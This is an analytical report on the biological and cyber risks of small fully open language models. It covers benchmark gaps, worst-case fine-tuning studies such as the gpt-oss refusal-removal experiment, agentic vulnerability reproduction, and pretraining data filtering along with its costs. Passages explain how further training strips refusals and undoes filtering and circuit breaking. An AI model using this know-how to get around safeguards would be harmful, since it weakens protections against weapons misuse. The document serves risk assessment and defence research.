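Small models catch up quickly on tests that reward reasoning. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in data up to August 2025 that models small enough to run on one high-end gaming graphics card, which costs under $2,500, match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The gap varies by test. Hunyuan-4B, a model from the Chinese company Tencent with about 4 billion parameters, scored 61.1% on GPQA, slightly above the 60% of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. On the broader MMLU-Pro, it scored 51.9%,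 against 77% for Claude. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the real lag may be longer.

*AgentFloor* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested how well open-weight models use software tools on tasks grouped into tiers by difficulty. Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, matched OpenAI's GPT-5 overall, within a 10-point margin set in advance, about nine months after GPT-5 came out. Gemma 4 did better than GPT-5 on the easiest tier but clearly worse on the hardest. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters were reliable enough for the two easiest tiers, but no open-weight model of any size reached 80% reliability on tasks that chain two tools.

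In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which are much larger, had trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyberattack skills in October 2026. Both figures include models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, so they are relevant to marginal risk but are little help in judging a 7-billion-parameter model.

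### How far the 32-billion-parameter models trail the leaders

Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 57.5% on GPQA. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored 85% and xAI's Grok 4 scored 87% in mid-2025, so the gap was already nearly 30 points when Olmo 3.1 came out late that year, and the leading models have improved since. Epoch AI's scores are comparable with those from Ettinger and colleagues, because the two sources differ by at most 4 points on each of the five models they both tested. Closed models first passed 57.5% in September 2024, about 15 months before Olmo 3.1 came out.

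The gap is smaller on WMDP than on harder tests because the strongest models score near WMDP's ceiling. The harder tests are more informative, but no published scores on them are available for the OLMo models. Scores are available for Meta's Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight coding model that also has 32 billion parameters. CWM's WMDP score, weighted by the number of questions in each subject, is about 68.7%, close to Olmo 3.1 Think's 67.3%. Meta compared CWM with larger open-weight models from 2025.

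| Test | CWM, 32B | gpt-oss-120b, 117B | Qwen3-Coder, 480B | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 78.1 | 86.3 | 83.2 | – |
| WMDP chemistry | 64.6 | 73.3 | 65.9 | – |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 63.6 | 61.4 | 69.0 | – |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 23.8 | 40.7 | 25.7 | 22.0 |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 31.2 | 48.1 | 33.2 | 31.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.7 | 47.4 | 38.5 | 33.0 |
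| BioLP-Bench (finding errors in lab procedures) | 17.7 | 25.0 | 12.5 | – |

On the three capabilities tests, which cover practical laboratory problems, the small model scored level with human experts answering questions in their own fields. This weakens the argument that small models stay below hazardous thresholds more than any WMDP score does, because these tests are closer to what a novice would need help with. The margins of error are wide, at 6 to 8 points either way, and the experts answer with little time and no laboratory. CWM also did worse than experts on ProtocolQA and the other LAB-Bench tests unless it could search the relevant papers. Still, a project's claim that its 32-billion-parameter model is far below expert level would be hard to defend with these scores.

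Size is also a poor predictor of scores among the larger models. Qwen3-Coder has 15 times as many parameters as CWM but scored only about 2 points higher on the virology and pathogens tests. gpt-oss-120b, with a quarter of Qwen3-Coder's parameters, scored much higher than both.

Meta concluded from tests that releasing CWM was unlikely to add much risk, because it did no better than models that people could already download. This is the marginal-risk defence, and Meta didn't claim that CWM was too small to be dangerous. Meta also assumed that a malicious user would have no expertise in language models, so it did not test what CWM could do after retraining.

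CWM was weak at practical hacking. It solved 10 of 40 professional-level security challenges, in line with the larger models. It did not fully break into any of ten practice machines, although Meta gave it ten attempts at each and told it what kinds of weakness to look for. Neither did the larger models. But progress has been fast. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

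For laboratory work, the most useful comparison is with the models in Active Site's trial, which gave novices no significant advantage. One of them, OpenAI's o3, scored roughly 42% on the same virology test, nearly twice CWM's score. On GPQA, the trial's leading models scored between 80% and 84%, while Olmo 3.1 Think scored 57.5%. A 32-billion-parameter model from 2025 was therefore clearly weaker than models that gave novices little help, so the argument from size holds for novices.

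This may not hold for the next generation. If a new 32-billion-parameter OLMo stayed 15 months behind the leaders on GPQA, it would have reached o3's level by about July 2026. Its virology score would probably rise more slowly, because troubleshooting experiments also depends on remembering obscure details. But gpt-oss-120b, which has fewer than four times as many parameters as the largest OLMo, came within about 2 points of o3 on the virology test by August 2025, less than four months after o3's release.

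## What further training and search tools add to a small model

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On one test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. After OpenAI's researchers trained it further, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

An open model's score at release is a lower bound on its capability, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further or connect it to a search engine. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats ordinary test results as a lower bound on the worst a model can do, and calls testing after hostile further training a necessary step before release. The same applies to the OLMo models' WMDP scores, which are also lower bounds. Many users lack the skill or motive to remove a model's safeguards, as the *International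 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges, but a few highly motivated people could be enough to cause harm.

### OpenAI's attempt to find the ceiling

Before the release of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous it could become (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could do a lot of further training but couldn't build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they made one version that almost never refused, trained another for biology with access to a web browser, and trained a third on hacking exercises.

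They compared these with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with the closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold.

In biology, the further-trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four main tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was still much worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although Wallace and colleagues had aimed part of the training at that weakness.

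In cybersecurity, the training barely helped. The score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss matched or trailed o3. No model, including o3, completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools, rather than missing security knowledge.

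OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area even after this training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues thought releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what open models already offered. They hadn't trained the other open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

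METR (2025) reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR also asked which results would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them.

No developer seems to have repeated the exercise for a later model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model known to its authors with published pre-release results of this kind. Wallace (2026), a conference version of the gpt-oss study, rewords the conclusion to say that the net new harm from the release is limited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists rigorous worst-case estimates as an unsolved problem.

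### The ceiling argument

A small project can't spend millions of dollars attacking its own model, but it may be able to borrow OpenAI's result. Suppose best(M) is the greatest hazardous ability that a realistic attacker could get out of model M, and T is the threshold. If A is a stronger model that someone has tested in this way, and B is the small project's model, the argument is

best(B) ≤ best(A) < T

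This argument works fairly well for the models of 2025. Pythia-12B and SmolLM3 are so far behind gpt-oss-120b that it's hard to imagine further training closing the gap. Olmo 3.1 32B is a closer case, but Meta's coding model of the same size did much worse than gpt-oss-120b on the virology test. I expect most careful reviewers to accept the argument for all three.

The claim that best(A) < T is less secure than it looks. Wallace and colleagues tried a handful of methods, so their result is a lower bound on the true maximum. They acknowledge that their training data was small and patchy, that their tools were simple, and that they did not try additional pretraining. The lack of additional pretraining matters most for fully open projects, because their published checkpoints make it easiest to do. Nobody outside OpenAI knows where T lies. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold because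 it had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so a model slightly weaker than o3 may not be far below the threshold.

The left-hand side, best(B) ≤ best(A), can fail because the two models were trained on different text. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. An OLMo model could be weaker in every general respect and still have knowledge that gpt-oss lacks. Wallace and colleagues found some evidence that this difference in data has a small effect. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had about twice as much biology in its pretraining data, did no better on biology than gpt-oss after they removed its refusals. This comparison tests the amount of biology text, so it is weaker evidence about the most hazardous documents.

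Further training can also move a smaller model ahead of a much larger one. *Scientific Agentic Intelligence via a Science-Aware Loop* (2026) describes SAIL, which IQuest Research made by training an open-weight Qwen model further on literature research and scientific coding. The Qwen model has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them on each token. Its average across twelve test scores was 42.9, about 10 points behind MiMo-V2.5-Pro, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. After the extra training, its average was 59.8, nearly 7 points ahead.

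MiMo would probably have regained its lead with the same training, so the example doesn't refute the ceiling argument, which assumes the stronger model is trained further too. It does show that scores at release are a poor guide to which model will be stronger after further training. Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted gains from more reinforcement learning on gpt-oss, which had already had a lot of it. A model that has had less may have more room to improve. IQuest Research also used agents built on leading AI models to diagnose SAIL's weaknesses and write new training tasks, and attackers can get similar help.

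The group released SAIL and most of its training data, which suggests that an attacker could start from a model someone else has retrained, without paying for the retraining. OpenAI's study left out this route. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the weights for others to build on.

The argument also covers only models weaker than gpt-oss-120b, so a future 32-billion-parameter OLMo that matched it would need its own test. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach the High threshold.

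### Answers in the supplied text

Instead of training a model further, a user can put the missing facts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. Each question had to be one that an expert could answer unaided and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but easy with it. The models took the test first closed-book, then open-book, with the abstract included.

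The 6.9-billion-parameter models did well when given the abstract, including the versions trained on filtered data. A post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up stopped the models from using the abstract. But no tested defence held against further training combined with the open-book test.

Small size and filtering both protect mainly by limiting what a model remembers, so supplied text gets around both at once.

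Model size made little difference to reading in tests of SAIL and fourteen other open-weight models. Given the full text of the relevant paper, the models with 35 billion parameters answered 85 to 95% of questions correctly, and those with 124 billion to 1.6 trillion answered 82 to 95%. Searching was harder. On a related test where the models had to find the evidence themselves, scores ranged from 8% to 88%, and the largest model scored lowest. Extra training by IQuest Research raised one 35-billion-parameter model's search score from 48% to 85%.

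The open-book test is easy by design, though. A model that picks the right option after reading one abstract has shown that it can understand the abstract, but not that it can find the right paper, notice that two papers disagree, or help someone whose experiment has failed.

### If the user can search, what does the model add?

O'Brien and colleagues argued in a 2025 footnote that a model is likely to offer "limited uplift" to an attacker who can give it a search tool, because the attacker could use the tool directly. The model saves some time but supplies little that the person couldn't have found by reading the same abstracts.

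This argument made sense for a chatbot that finds and summarises a page. Taken to its limit, it also weakens the case for filtering, because a person can look up easily found facts whether or not the model has memorised them. Filtering would then matter mainly for knowledge that is hard to find or hard to recognise as relevant.

Kyle O'Brien, the study's lead author, no longer finds the reply convincing. In autumn 2026 he judged that it had relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025 and underestimated what agents would do. Agents are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools and checking the results. He gave his own work as an example. He knows how to program, yet he gets enormous help from a group of Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock.

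O'Brien argues that uplift can come from labour as well as information. A person may know every step of a project and still not have the weeks it takes to read 300 papers, write the analysis code and fix it when it breaks. An agent can do that work, unlike a search engine. But O'Brien's agents run on some of the strongest closed models, and his work happens on a computer. His experience is good evidence against the general form of the 2025 reply, though whether it applies to a 7- or 32-billion-parameter model depends on how well such models work as agents.

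### Small open models as agents

Small models can already do part of the work in security tasks. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen models with 4 to 35 billion parameters on ten known software flaws. Given the program's source code and a description of the flaw, the model had to produce an input that crashed the flawed version but not the repaired one. Each model ran on a single graphics card and had three tries at each task, of up to two hours each. The table shows how many tries succeeded.

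| Model | Six easier tasks (18 tries) | Four harder tasks (12 tries) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 17 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6, 27B | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.8, 27B | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.8, 27B, compressed to run faster | 13 | 8 |

Size mattered on the harder tasks, where the two smallest models solved none of them. But the newest 27-billion-parameter model did much better than the oldest one of the same size. García-Carrasco and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier study in which none of eight open models could exploit a real, recently disclosed flaw, while GPT-4 exploited most of them. Almost every run they examined identified the faulty part of the program, but the failed runs did not turn that diagnosis into a working input.

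Almost any input solved two of the six tasks, which slightly inflates the small models' scores. But the time limit held the newest model back by cutting off seven of the full-precision version's twelve tries at the harder tasks. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on another security test, whose published rules limit the number of messages an agent can send. When they relaxed the limit, open-weight models took the top scores, and the best of them matched the strongest closed models at less than a tenth of the cost. Not all of their models were small, but the result is another reason to treat a published score as a lower bound on what a model can do.

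Small open models still seem to be far behind the leading models on the hardest security work, although nobody seems to have tested them and the best closed models on the same hard tasks. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether agents can turn real flaws into working attacks, which is harder than causing a crash. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. The leading models have also improved quickly since the gpt-oss study, in which Wallace and colleagues found every model they evaluated well below High in cybersecurity. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports OpenAI's scores on a hacking exercise, which rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. A year after the study, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses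 security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

Further training can bring a small model close to leading models on a narrow scientific task. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports this result for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a test of scientific data analysis, after training on that kind of task. Some of the gain probably came from learning the structure of the test. Biology was the weakest subject across the models.

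*BioAgent Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step analysis of biological data, found that open-weight models were closing the gap with the best closed models but were still behind. Small models trained for one kind of research can adapt badly to another. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) found that access to tools improved the factual accuracy of every open-weight model it covered, but that DR Tulu, a small research agent from Ai2, did poorly. One possible reason is that DR Tulu was fitted too closely to the tools and tests used in its training.

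## What filtering removes and what it costs

A user can give a small model much of the filtered information through a search tool, so filtering protects against only part of the risk. It could still be worth doing if it does little harm to the model's other abilities, but until 2025 there was hardly any public evidence on that. The obvious experiment is to train the same model with and without the hazardous text, which few groups outside the large companies can afford. Stella Biderman told Fortune (2025) that the companies could easily do this kind of work but are "incredibly secretive" about it.

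EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute ran the experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch with the design of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, one on ordinary text and the others on the same text with dual-use biology removed. Everything else was identical, so any difference between the models comes from the missing text or from chance.

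### How the filter works

The filter has two stages, a word list and a classifier. To make the word list, the team started with about 15,000 of the research papers that the WMDP developers had labelled as closely related to their biology questions. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text and then check whether each term, taken alone, pointed to biological risk. The team dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178.

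A simple program searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two, including about 92% of the web pages, go straight into the training set. The rest can go to the classifier, which is a small language model. The team trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents to separate text related to biological threats from other biology and from everything else.

The strong filter deletes every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter works the same way in pretraining but uses the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The team replaced the removed midtraining documents with scientific documents that the classifier had cleared, so the amount of science in the training data stayed about the same. Every model trained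 on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered models trained on a little of their text twice to reach that total.

### What the filtered models lost

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The robust subset and the cloze version are the two stricter forms of the WMDP biology test, and blind guessing scores 25% on both.

| Filter | Robust subset | Cloze version | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
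|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

On the cloze version, the strong filter reduced the model's score to chance. On the robust subset, the unfiltered model appears to have known about 24% of the answers by the guessing formula, and the filtered models 12 to 14%. The differences between the filters are about the size of the sampling error, but the drop from the unfiltered model is several times larger.

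On the general tests other than LAMBADA, the strong filter lowered the average score by less than a point, from 59.0% to 58.3%, and the weak filter caused no detectable loss, with an average of 59.2%. When LAMBADA is included, the weak filter appears to improve the average by almost two points, and nearly all of that gain comes from LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. That test is noisy, since the unfiltered model scored 47.1% on it in this comparison and 51.9% in another part of the paper.

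O'Brien and colleagues write on EleutherAI's blog that they were surprised by how little the model's performance fell after they filtered out close to a tenth of the training data, most of it probably harmless. They concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

The team made sure that its unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model had knowledge for the filter to remove. They trained it only until it scored 50% on the full WMDP biology test, and made academic text 30% of the midtraining mix partly to reach that score. Even so, training took relatively little compute, about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP by the usual estimate, roughly the same as Pythia-12B. OLMo 2 7B scored 67% although its developers weren't aiming for this test, so an ordinary modern 7-billion-parameter model has more of this knowledge for a filter to remove.

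I worry more about how closely the filter matches the test. The team built the word list from labelled papers that include the sources of the WMDP questions. A filter for actual weapons knowledge would have no such set of source papers to draw on, and might miss more. The study also covers only one model size and one subject, uses only multiple-choice questions, and includes no instruction-trained models.

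### Anthropic's version

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The researchers scored every pretraining document with a classifier, removed those above a threshold, and trained pairs of models with and without the removed text. Filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics or natural science.

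That looks like a much smaller effect, but the unfiltered model was barely above chance to begin with. A fairer comparison is the share of the above-chance score that each filter removed:

share removed = (unfiltered − filtered) / (unfiltered − 25)

Filtering removed 33% of the model's score above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points) in Chen and colleagues' study. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, the strong filter lowered the score on the full biology test from 52.8% to 39.9%, which removed 46% of the score above the 25% expected from guessing. The weak filter removed 42%. The two studies roughly agree, although they used different questions and models, and Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized.

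They also found that a classifier can perform better in testing than in actual filtering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on their labelled examples but was too expensive to run on every document, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a small classifier had flagged. A model trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data. The labelled examples were written by a language model, and real web pages are probably messier. A project that chooses a filter for its classification scores may get much less protection than it expects.

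### How long the ignorance lasts

People who download a model can try to teach it what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by training the finished models on 305 million tokens of the labelled papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but still did worse on WMDP than the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, the post-training method that had stopped models from using supplied abstracts, failed after a small amount of the same training. Even training on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

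The team also added deliberately false biology to the midtraining data, on the theory that a misinformed model would be harder to teach than an ignorant one. This didn't help, and sometimes it raised the scores.

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier defences, most of which failed within a few hundred. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of one such run at only about $50 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more. They expect data to be the real obstacle, because even WMDP's fairly harmless papers and questions were expensive to assemble, and truly hazardous text would be harder to collect. That seems right for a lone novice, but it is less reassuring about someone who already has the papers.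 Nobody has measured how much good data an attacker needs.

In other experiments, filtering was easier to undo. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn from protein sequences as chatbots learn from text. Fully restoring a 3-billion-parameter model's ability to predict viral sequences cost $47 to $79. *DETER* (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, in language models of up to about a billion parameters. The largest filtered model matched the unfiltered one after training on 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel.

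*DETER* adds a step called suppression. During pretraining, the developer occasionally uses the unwanted text to adjust the parameters so that the model gets worse at predicting it. This raised the figure to about 2 million tokens, still only 0.01% of what the model had trained on.

Part of the gap between 100,000 tokens and 305 million must come from the measure. *DETER* measures how well a model predicts medical text, and a model can learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer questions about them. Its model was also about a seventh the size of the one in the other study. Still, filtering is best thought of as a delay whose length depends on the attacker's data, and it is most effective against an attacker who has none.

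### Compute and money

The filter itself is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the most thorough version added 0.83% to the computation for one training run. That includes creating the classifier's training examples, which accounted for about half of it. Processing the text took roughly 140 million operations per token, averaged over all the text. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so a larger model makes the filter relatively cheaper:

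- at 3 billion parameters (SmolLM3), 140 million / 18 billion ≈ 0.8%
- at 32 billion parameters (Olmo 3), 140 million / 192 billion ≈ 0.07%

These estimates exclude the one-off step of building the classifier. They are probably a little low for Olmo 3, whose data mix has many more scientific papers for the classifier to process.

Counting operations also understates the work of filtering, because much of it is searching for words on ordinary processors. The whole filtering run used 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, or about 2,900 chip-hours, while training one of the models took about 15,600. If the time grows in proportion to the amount of text, filtering Olmo 3's 5.7 trillion tokens would take about 30,000 chip-hours. At about $2 per chip-hour, the price implied by Ai2's figures, that is $60,000, or about 2% of the $2.75 million for the 32-billion-parameter run. The 7-billion-parameter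 model could use the same filtered text at no extra cost.

Measuring a filter's effect costs much more than running the filter. The contract for all of the study's pretraining runs came to $476,000, and another company donated the chips for developing the filters. A project that only needs a filtered model can skip most of those runs, but measuring the effect requires training a matching unfiltered model. For Olmo 3, that would cost another $2.75 million, although a comparison at 7 billion parameters would cost far less.

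Filtering could also hurt a project that is short of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a paper on quality filters, argues that discarding data becomes less attractive as available compute grows and text runs out. Ai2 isn't short of text yet, since its pretraining pool for Olmo 3 could lose 8% and still hold far more than the model used.

### The cost to legitimate biology

The general tests give little information about how filtering affects the people who would miss the removed text most. O'Brien and colleagues looked at random samples of the removed text and found that most of the midtraining documents were scientific papers, commonly on biomedicine, public health and virology. The samples include a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells in hepatitis B patients, a news story on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball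 tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. On the team's labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were not targets.

A doctor or a vaccine researcher would notice the first kind of loss, but the study didn't measure how much. The team tested high-school and college biology separately and saw little change. It left virology and medical genetics out of its measures of harmless knowledge because those subjects overlap so much with WMDP. A lower score in those fields therefore counts as success, even if it makes the model less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers.

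For a project like OLMo, the loss of biomedical papers is the strongest objection to filtering, ahead of compute. Ai2 chose Olmo 3's data mix partly to make the model good at science, and a filter that mostly deletes biomedical papers works against that aim. The loss would matter less for SmolLM3, a general assistant with 3 billion parameters.

More precise filters should reduce the damage. One of the models released by EleutherAI used a laxer classifier setting, which removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, go further and filter individual tokens within documents. Training then either ignores the flagged tokens when updating the model or replaces them with a blank marker. They tested this by trying to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. For the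 same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens harmed biology less than removing whole documents did.

Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that a model without knowledge of a subject can't learn to refuse questions about it. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep sensitive knowledge in removable parts of a model. The method adds a small module for each sensitive subject and trains it mainly on text about that subject. Deleting a module leaves a model much like one trained on filtered data. This suits a company that wants to give trusted customers the full version. A fully open project would have to publish the model without its modules, which gives much the same result as filtering, though it could still give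 vetted biologists access to the complete version.

Neither approach helps if dangerous knowledge can't be separated from useful knowledge. Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the modular method, says that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* raises the possibility that models could infer unsafe facts from harmless documents that would pass every filter.

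### Smaller and larger models

Filtering removes more from larger models, because they would have learned more. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At 1.8 billion, document filtering left the model predicting medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute, and token filtering left it only as well as one trained with 1/7,000. Roland and colleagues also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with little change on other subjects.

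Maiwald and colleagues saw the same effect in protein models. On one task, when the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the shortfall came from a single family of viruses. Larger models also needed more additional training to recover.

These results partly support the argument from size. Rathi and Radford used medicine because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show any signal on dangerous abilities, and below 1.8 billion parameters their unfiltered models were too weak even for the medical exams. Filtering the training data of the smallest Pythia or Olmicro models would remove almost no dangerous ability. But by the usual rule for such experiments, about 20 training tokens per parameter, a 1.8-billion-parameter model is trained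 on about 36 billion tokens. SmolLM2 is nearly the same size but was trained on trillions, so its developers can't assume that it learned as little.

No one seems to have published a language-model filtering experiment of this kind at 32 billion parameters. The trend suggests that a filter would have a larger effect there than at 7 billion, and it would use a smaller share of the compute.

Cybersecurity is a larger gap. Small open models already do useful work as agents in this area, and Roland and colleagues included it only as a set of research papers in an 800-million-parameter model. Much hacking skill is ordinary programming skill, and a project can hardly remove code from its training data.

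### What other fully open projects do

EleutherAI has shown that a model can be fully open and trained on data filtered for hazardous content. It published 18 models from the study, most with intermediate checkpoints, along with the training mixes and filtering code. These are research models, though, and weaker than others of their size.

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) come closest to stating the argument from size in *Apertus 1.5*, their report on a fully open model family from Swiss public institutions. In an appendix on manual tests before release, they write that testing for help with weapons is not a primary concern for an open model of medium size. Their remark is about testing, and a project could skip the tests and still filter its data. But the larger Apertus is medium-sized only by the standards of 2026. It has 70 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest OLMo,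 and has now trained on about 17 trillion tokens, or roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 70% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The first Apertus did score lower on WMDP than several models a tenth of its size, so Xu and colleagues may well be right about their model, but not because of its size.

The Apertus developers do filter out other material, including personal information and pages whose owners asked that they not be used for training. The first report, *Apertus* (2025), also has a section on toxicity filtering. A toxicity filter is not a substitute for a hazard filter. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text. When the prompt included examples of harmful answers, the model scored 0.85 for compliance, compared with 0.67 for its unfiltered counterpart. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise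 facts, which come from few documents, and fails for attitudes, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

A hazard filter would also be harder to build for Apertus than for Pythia, because the first version of Apertus was trained on text in over 1,000 languages and the new one takes images and audio. The classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' study was trained only on English, and they think this made it misclassify translation exercises.

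It is less clear what the developers of Marin, K2-V2, Nvidia's Nemotron and the newest OLMo and SmolLM models do about hazardous text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered. O'Brien and colleagues point out that no developer that reports filtering hazardous text, OpenAI included, has described the method, the amount removed or the effect. Where a project publishes its training text, outsiders can run a word list like EleutherAI's over it and count the matches.

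### The removed documents

Filtering produces a collection of the documents flagged as dangerous, which is awkward for a project that publishes everything. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to release theirs, and they redacted parts of the prompts they used to build the filter.

Withholding the removed documents hides less than it seems to. The web pages came from DCLM, a public collection, so the removed ones are still available among some 400 million others. Any project that names its sources and publishes its filtered text has the same problem, since comparing the two shows what is missing. The withheld collection would save an attacker some sorting but perhaps little else. In further training, the team's models learned less from 80,000 of the removed documents that the classifier had scored as most hazardous than from the labelled papers. The team expects that gap to shrink if an attacker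 has everything the filter removed.

Withholding the deleted text makes a project less open. Outsiders can still see everything the model learned from, but they can't easily check whether the filter deleted the right things, and the printed samples suggest that it often didn't. A project could publish its filtering rules, the amount removed from each source and a random sample of the deleted text, which is close to what EleutherAI did. It could also let researchers download the full set after registering, as the WMDP developers did with their labelled papers.

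## Deciding when a fully open project should start filtering

A project has to decide whether to filter out hazardous data before pretraining starts, long before anyone can test the finished model. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 45 days, according to Ettinger and colleagues. If the finished model had then received a worrying WMDP score, Ai2 would have had to start again or try to remove the knowledge through unlearning, which *DETER* notes is quickly undone by further training.

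A fully open project can't rely on filtering only its midtraining data, even though that stage is short and can be rerun. Ai2, for example, publishes the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, so anyone could download it and run their own midtraining on any text they chose. The project therefore needs a rule it can apply before pretraining, based on information it already has or on a forecast.

### Six possible rules

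The cut-offs below are illustrations, and no project or regulator seems to have adopted any of them for this purpose.

The simplest rule is to start filtering at a set parameter count, say 10 billion. The count is known from the start, and larger models do hold more rare facts. But it doesn't reflect how long the model trained or on what data. Developers of biological models, which learn from genomes or protein sequences, already filter, though their models are typically smaller than the leading language models. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering these developers' safeguard of choice. They cite Evo 2, which was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and ESM3-open, which was trained without many viral proteins.

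A compute threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, accounts for both model size and training length. Developers already estimate compute for legal reasons, so the rule adds no work. But the threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. For example, Olmo 3 32B used slightly less compute than OLMo 2 32B and scored about 9 points higher on WMDP.

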